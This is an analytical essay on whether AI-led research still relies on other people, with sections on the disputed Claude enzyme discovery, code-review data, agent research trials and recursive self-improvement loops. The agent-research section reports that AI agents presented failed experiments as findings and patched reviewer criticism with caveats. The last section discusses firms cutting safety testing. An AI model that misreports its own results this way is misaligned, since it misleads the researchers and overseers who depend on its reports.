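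Telling copies of a model to play different roles may not make them very different. Jwalapuram and colleagues found that the roles in automatically designed groups were often redundant, and that many of the groups in effect answered the same question several times. A model judged that the voices in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning differed more in personality and expertise than those of ordinary models, but such differences in manner don't mean that the voices draw on different knowledge.

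Using different models is a more promising remedy, though the results so far are modest. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed groups on the web research task. Mixed groups with a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups of only the stronger model. Those that debated scored 2 points higher, which the team attributes mainly to the stronger model. Mixing added variety but reduced the groups' ability, because weaker models replaced stronger ones. A fairer test would compare groups of equally able models from different companies with copies of just one of those models.

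AI could also make human ideas more alike. In *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) cite earlier studies in which text from language models was more uniform than text by people, even when researchers made the models' choices more random. They then use Henrich's model of skill to work out how this could affect a society. They assume that AI reduces both the loss in copying (*α*) and the spread of results (*β*), and that it reduces them more when it does the work than when it only gives advice.

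The table applies Henrich's formula to a group of 10,000 learners, with the percentage reductions that Zhong and colleagues use in their main example.

| Use of AI | Loss in copying (*α*) | Spread of results (*β*) | Gain in skill per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 1 | 2.8 |
| AI gives advice | 5.6 | 0.95 | 3.7 |
| AI does the work | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.4 |

In a simulation by Zhong and colleagues, people who let AI do the work improve most at first, because they lose least when they copy the best performer. Their results then become so similar that later generations have no outstanding performer to copy, and the society that only takes advice from AI moves ahead after 18 generations. The simulation assumes that AI reduces both the losses in copying and the variation in results, so it shows how uniformity could slow progress but not how much AI has slowed it.

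The same formula is more favorable to a group of copies. Software can pass on a result exactly, which makes *α* zero. Even if the copies' results varied only a tenth as much as people's, 10,000 attempts would produce a gain of about 1 per generation, and a generation of software could be far shorter than a human one. Uniformity would therefore slow the group's progress but not stop it, as long as the group could tell which attempt was best.

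## How far AI-led research still depends on others

Experiments with groups of agents mostly use problems with known answers, but by 2026 companies were also using AI in real research and engineering. If the 2015 commenter is right that the network does the inventing, a large gain in AI ability should bring only a small gain in finished work there, because everyone else's speed still limits progress.

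But a small gain would not prove the claim, because several things can delay research and the commenter's argument concerns only the first one in this table.

| What the work waits for | What would shorten the wait | Effect on a leading company |
|---|---|---|
| Other minds, for ideas or judgement the AI lacks | Contact with people or AIs that have them | Ties the leader to the network |
| Physical experiments | More laboratories, faster instruments, better choice of tests | Slows the leader and its rivals alike |
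| Computing power | More chips, more efficient software | Favours whoever owns the most chips |
| Human approval | A decision to check less | Holds only as long as the company waits |

The kinds are hard to separate in practice, because one colleague may supply an idea, run the experiment and sign off the result.

### Who discovered the enzyme system

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria. According to Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), Claude did so "with only high-level direction from our scientists". The system includes a reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. The enzyme's gene sits beside a second gene, whose function nobody knows, and a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats. The repeats look like those of CRISPR, a bacterial defence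 that biologists turned into a tool for editing genes.

*Claude AI discovers CRISPR-like gene-editing system* (Goel, 2026) reports that about 950 Claude agents searched more than 200,000 known reverse transcriptases in 21 hours and narrowed some 3,500 candidates to 20. One agent noticed repeats in raw DNA, counted them, measured the gaps between them and checked the literature for earlier descriptions. Anthropic supplied all these figures and estimates that the same search would take an expert weeks or months.

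If all 950 agents ran for the full 21 hours, they put in almost 20,000 hours of work. A biologist puts in about 500 hours in three months. So the agents saved time by working in parallel, as a large group of people would, but one company ran them all.

Within days Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputed that the finding was new. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports that his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that, in his view, Anthropic's finding matched that research. He says he found the enzymes in 2022. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, a Russian summary of reporting by the New York Times, his group had also identified the associated RNA molecules more than a year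 before the announcement. The group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says Claude tracked down by itself.

The group had published none of this. In elDiarioAR's interview *Un biólogo español también sospecha que la IA le robó sus ideas*, Mestre says Claude had access to his thesis manuscript, the laboratory's shared folders and his emails with collaborators. He also says he has no proof that the discovery came from any of this material.

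| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Identifying the enzyme itself | Earlier researchers, who found it in a giant virus |
| Deciding to look for unusual reverse transcriptases | Anthropic's scientists |
| Searching the database and noticing the repeats | Claude agents, by Anthropic's account; Mestre says his group already knew the sequences |
| Showing that the repeats produce short RNAs | Anthropic's scientists, in the laboratory; Mestre says his group had found the RNAs earlier |
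| Working out what the system does in nature | Nobody so far |

Mestre thinks Claude may have been trained on his material, or Anthropic's scientists may have known more, and steered the search more, than the announcement suggests. He calls the second explanation more plausible in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, a CNN report carried by Scripps News. According to The Insider, Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description, that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists had no access to those conversations.

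If Claude did learn from Mestre's drafts, it depended on another mind, but that kind of dependence would help a leading company more than restrain it. Many scientists now discuss unpublished work with commercial models. A company that trained on those conversations would get ideas from the whole network of scientists before they got them from each other. Nobody has shown that Anthropic did this.

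If Anthropic's scientists steered the search, people did some of the choosing that is scarce in Weitzman's model. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the preprint's six authors are senior molecular biologists. The lead author used to work in the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR. But these scientists work for Anthropic, so their part in the search shows that the AI needed a handful of experts whom a company can hire, a much weaker dependence than the one the commenter had in mind.

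If neither happened, the case is a multiple discovery. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model* adds that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, said a Stanford team had independently described a comparable but distinct system. Three groups would then have found similar systems within a few years, at least two of them using the same data. That would suggest that what the discovery required was already available to any capable searcher.

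To narrow this down, someone who doesn't know the answer could give the same instruction to another company's model that has no access to the announcement. If that model also found the repeats, neither Mestre's drafts nor hidden steering would be needed to explain the result.

### Waiting for the laboratory

The search took 21 hours, about half a per cent of the roughly six months between Anthropic forming its biology group in the spring of 2026 and the announcement. An AI that finished the search in a second would have brought the announcement forward by less than a day. Human scientists did all the laboratory work, and they still have to find out what the biological system does. Mestre denies that it resembles CRISPR at all, and only further experiments can settle the question.

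This limit comes mainly from the need for physical experiments, and it would hold back a network of ten thousand biologists as much as it holds back one AI. But it also involves some dependence on other people. Yuval Elani, who works on biochemical technologies at Imperial College London, told CNN that a good student does fiddly, one-off experimental tasks almost by instinct and that robots aren't close to managing them. This is the undocumented know-how that Vinding wrote about. Anthropic says it wants agents to collaborate with humans in every step of biology research, which is slightly at odds with its claim that Claude made the discovery autonomously.

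A more able AI could also shorten laboratory work by making better choices about what to test. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes a project in which two Claude models designed proteins to bind to 15 targets, with little human involvement after the first instructions. Overall, more than 20 per cent of each model's designs bound to their targets, but the rate ranged from zero to 90 per cent depending on the target. If one design in five works, perfect judgement could reduce the number of tests per success by at most a factor of five, but it could help far more with targets for which no design worked.

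These figures are also Anthropic's own, and most of the targets were standard ones that researchers had studied extensively. The company expects that expert protein designers would still improve the results by guiding Claude as it works, though it didn't measure by how much.

### A proof in 88 hours

Mathematics needs no laboratory, so an AI should be able to make progress there more easily without outside help. A few weeks before the enzyme announcement, OpenAI announced progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for flowing fluids always have smooth solutions. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System*, an internal model worked on it for about 88 hours using thousands of agents. OpenAI said its result covered only part of the problem and nobody had yet verified it independently.

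If the result holds up, it weakens the commenter's argument, but it doesn't support the idea of a lone genius either. Two thousand agents working for 88 hours put in 176,000 hours, or about 88 working years for one mathematician. OpenAI would have used its own computers to make the many attempts that usually come from a whole field.

elDiarioAR mentions suspicions that OpenAI's work drew on the ideas of two Spanish mathematicians who were studying the problem. Even if it did, the AI could have got those ideas by reading and would not have needed the mathematicians' continued participation.

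AI-led research still depends on others to check its results. Suppose that finding a proof takes 88 hours and that referees need a year to check it. An AI that found proofs ten times as fast would shorten the whole process by less than 1 per cent. In mathematics, this delay comes from waiting for human approval, so a company that trusts its own checks can build on a result the same day, while outsiders wait for the referees.

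Skipping the checks, however, lets errors carry over into later work. If one result in twenty is wrong and a new proof relies on ten results, there is about a 40 per cent chance that at least one of them is wrong. Even a company in a hurry would therefore want its results checked, though software could do this wherever the proof is formal.

### What happened when developers wrote twice as much

Software offers better evidence than either announcement, because firms record every change and outside researchers have analysed the records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally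 review before it becomes part of the product. The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. Some of that rise reflects changes that affected everyone, so He and colleagues also compared developers who had started using AI with their coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14 and 18 per cent after developers started using AI, but neither figure is statistically secure. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with experience.

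Pull requests across the company grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, but the company kept the work from piling up.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying these shares by the volume shows that the number of pull requests on which a person wrote a comment grew by about two thirds, hardly faster than the number of reviewers. People's attention was scarce, so although they approved far more changes without commenting, they did not manage to think about many more.

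The commenter could count this in favour of the network, since colleagues' judgement could not keep up with the machine. But the company went ahead without most of that judgement, and little seemed to go wrong, as developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. That measure is coarse and misses breakdowns and code that is hard to maintain, so the harm may come later. On the evidence so far, human review served mostly as approval, and the company dropped most of it within months of the target.

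AI code review may not have reduced the burden on human reviewers. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) combines a survey of developers with interviews, and its results do not support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of reviewing a higher volume of code. The interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they already have too much to review, so the survey can't show how they would have coped without it.

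He and his colleagues found one pattern that better fits a need for other minds. Using AI raised output by 44 per cent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only about 12 per cent in older ones, an increase that may be due to chance. Old programs contain many decisions that nobody wrote down, and a developer may have to ask whoever made them. But the newer code also uses more modern technology, which could also explain the gap, and the study can't separate the two explanations.

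### From written code to used software

An increase in one company's pull requests doesn't show whether people get more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and counted their commits, the changes they save. Commits rose by 40 per cent with tools that complete a line of code, by 140 per cent once developers also had interactive agents, and by 180 per cent once they had agents that work autonomously. Releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps grew moderately and total usage did not grow.

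This result is the closest match to the commenter's prediction. A commit can be trivial, so a rise of 180 per cent probably overstates the extra work. Still, a large gain in one part of the process clearly became a small gain at the end. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to human bottlenecks. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort at 0.25, which means more of one does little to make up for a lack of the other.

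With an elasticity that low, even unlimited AI would achieve little while human effort stayed fixed. Under the formula for two inputs, output could rise by at most 26 per cent if AI and human effort had equal weight at the start. If human effort had only a tenth of the weight, output could slightly more than double. Yudkowsky's guesses about faster researchers implied a much higher elasticity.

The low figure comes from firms that had only recently acquired the tools. The company that He and colleagues studied took ten months to reach the target. Most of the gain came as developers used the tools more, and the company changed how it reviewed code during that time. Firms that have had years to reorganise should be able to replace more human effort than Demirer and colleagues observed. Nobody knows how much more, because no firm has yet had autonomous agents for years.

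The human effort includes both deciding what a program should do, which requires judgement, and agreeing to release it, which may only mean giving permission. The elasticity doesn't separate the two, so it shows that people were limiting output but not whether their ideas were needed.

Flat usage probably has another cause, which is that people have limited time to use apps. This limits what a developer can sell, but it would not limit an AI company that writes software for its own research, because that software needs no outside users.

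### Agents that attempt AI research

AI companies use their models for their own research. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that this claim does not appear in the 81-page system card, the technical document describing GPT-5.6 Sol. They also list evaluations in which agents beat human experts at improving a fixed score, such as the speed of training a small language model.

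Kirgis and colleagues tested agents without a fixed score, because such a score removes the need to decide what is worth doing. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model, extra money for experiments and full web access. The agent had to write its own paper, which the original authors then graded as if reviewing for the conference.

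The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors firmly rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had more trouble testing ideas than coming up with them. They proposed approaches much like those of the original authors, and the graders gave the papers 3 and 2 out of 4 for originality, but 2 and 1 for quality. The agents then tested their ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented the failures as findings. In both projects, they gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

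These agents had enough computing power and permission. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent and with hours to spare. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times. The reviewers never accepted one, and they pointed out many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents usually responded by adding caveats. When the team repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software around the model, nearly all of the same failures appeared.

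The agents lacked judgement about when a result is good enough and when to start again. This supports the commenter if only experienced people can supply such judgement, because an AI would then need other minds for the most important part of research. But in the original papers a few authors supplied it over several months, and nothing in the experiment suggests that a better model couldn't learn to do the same. The agents also failed to use the reviews they received, which suggests that they lacked the individual ability to act on a colleague's advice.

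The study would test the commenter's claim more directly if the authors had given some agents an hour of advice on the second day. A large improvement would show that the agents needed a little outside judgement, while no improvement would suggest that they could not use it. The existing results also come from only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Kirgis and colleagues accept this, but they call the papers unambiguously poor and have published one for others to judge.

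### Whether the improvements feed back

The speed of takeoff depends more on whether AI's contribution to research improves the next AI enough to keep the process going than on whether AI can write one good paper. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this process as a set of loops. Each link has an elasticity, which is the percentage by which one quantity rises when the quantity before it rises by 1 per cent. Whether progress accelerates depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop.

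Suppose a 10 per cent improvement in AI makes a laboratory's research only 3 per cent more productive, because people still do much of the work, and 10 per cent more productive research improves AI by 8 per cent. The elasticities are 0.3 and 0.8, and their product is 0.24. An initial 10 per cent improvement in AI then leads to a further 2.4 per cent, which leads to a further 0.6 per cent, and the total never reaches 14 per cent. Each round would bring more improvement than the one before if the product were above 1, which would require the first elasticity to rise from 0.3 to more than 1.25 with the second unchanged.

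From what they call a back-of-the-envelope calculation, Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops are not yet strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself, though the loops seem to be getting stronger. Tadepalli's central estimates for a similar condition were just high enough for acceleration. The disagreement means little because the two calculations measure different things and both are rough.

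The economists also distinguish narrow ability, such as doing well on tests of AI research, from the broad ability to do other valuable work. An AI could quickly improve its narrow ability without improving its broad ability. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment were somewhat like this, since they could do the engineering but not judge their own results. A takeoff that relied on narrow ability alone might stop at the first problem that required broad ability.

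Some of the gain also disappears between one model and the next. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the whole system of models, tests, training and deployment as what improves. It includes the share of each gain that survives this process and the delay before that share leads to better research. For example, a model that could make research 40 per cent more productive might raise productivity by only 20 per cent if half of the researchers are not allowed to use it until safety testing ends.

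That part of the loss comes from the need for approval, and a company can reduce it by testing less. The firm that He and colleagues studied cut back human review when its reviewers could no longer keep up with the volume of work, and the only pressure on it was a target set by its own management. An AI company that fears falling behind a rival would have a stronger motive to cut testing, even though its tests are meant to find out whether a model is dangerous.
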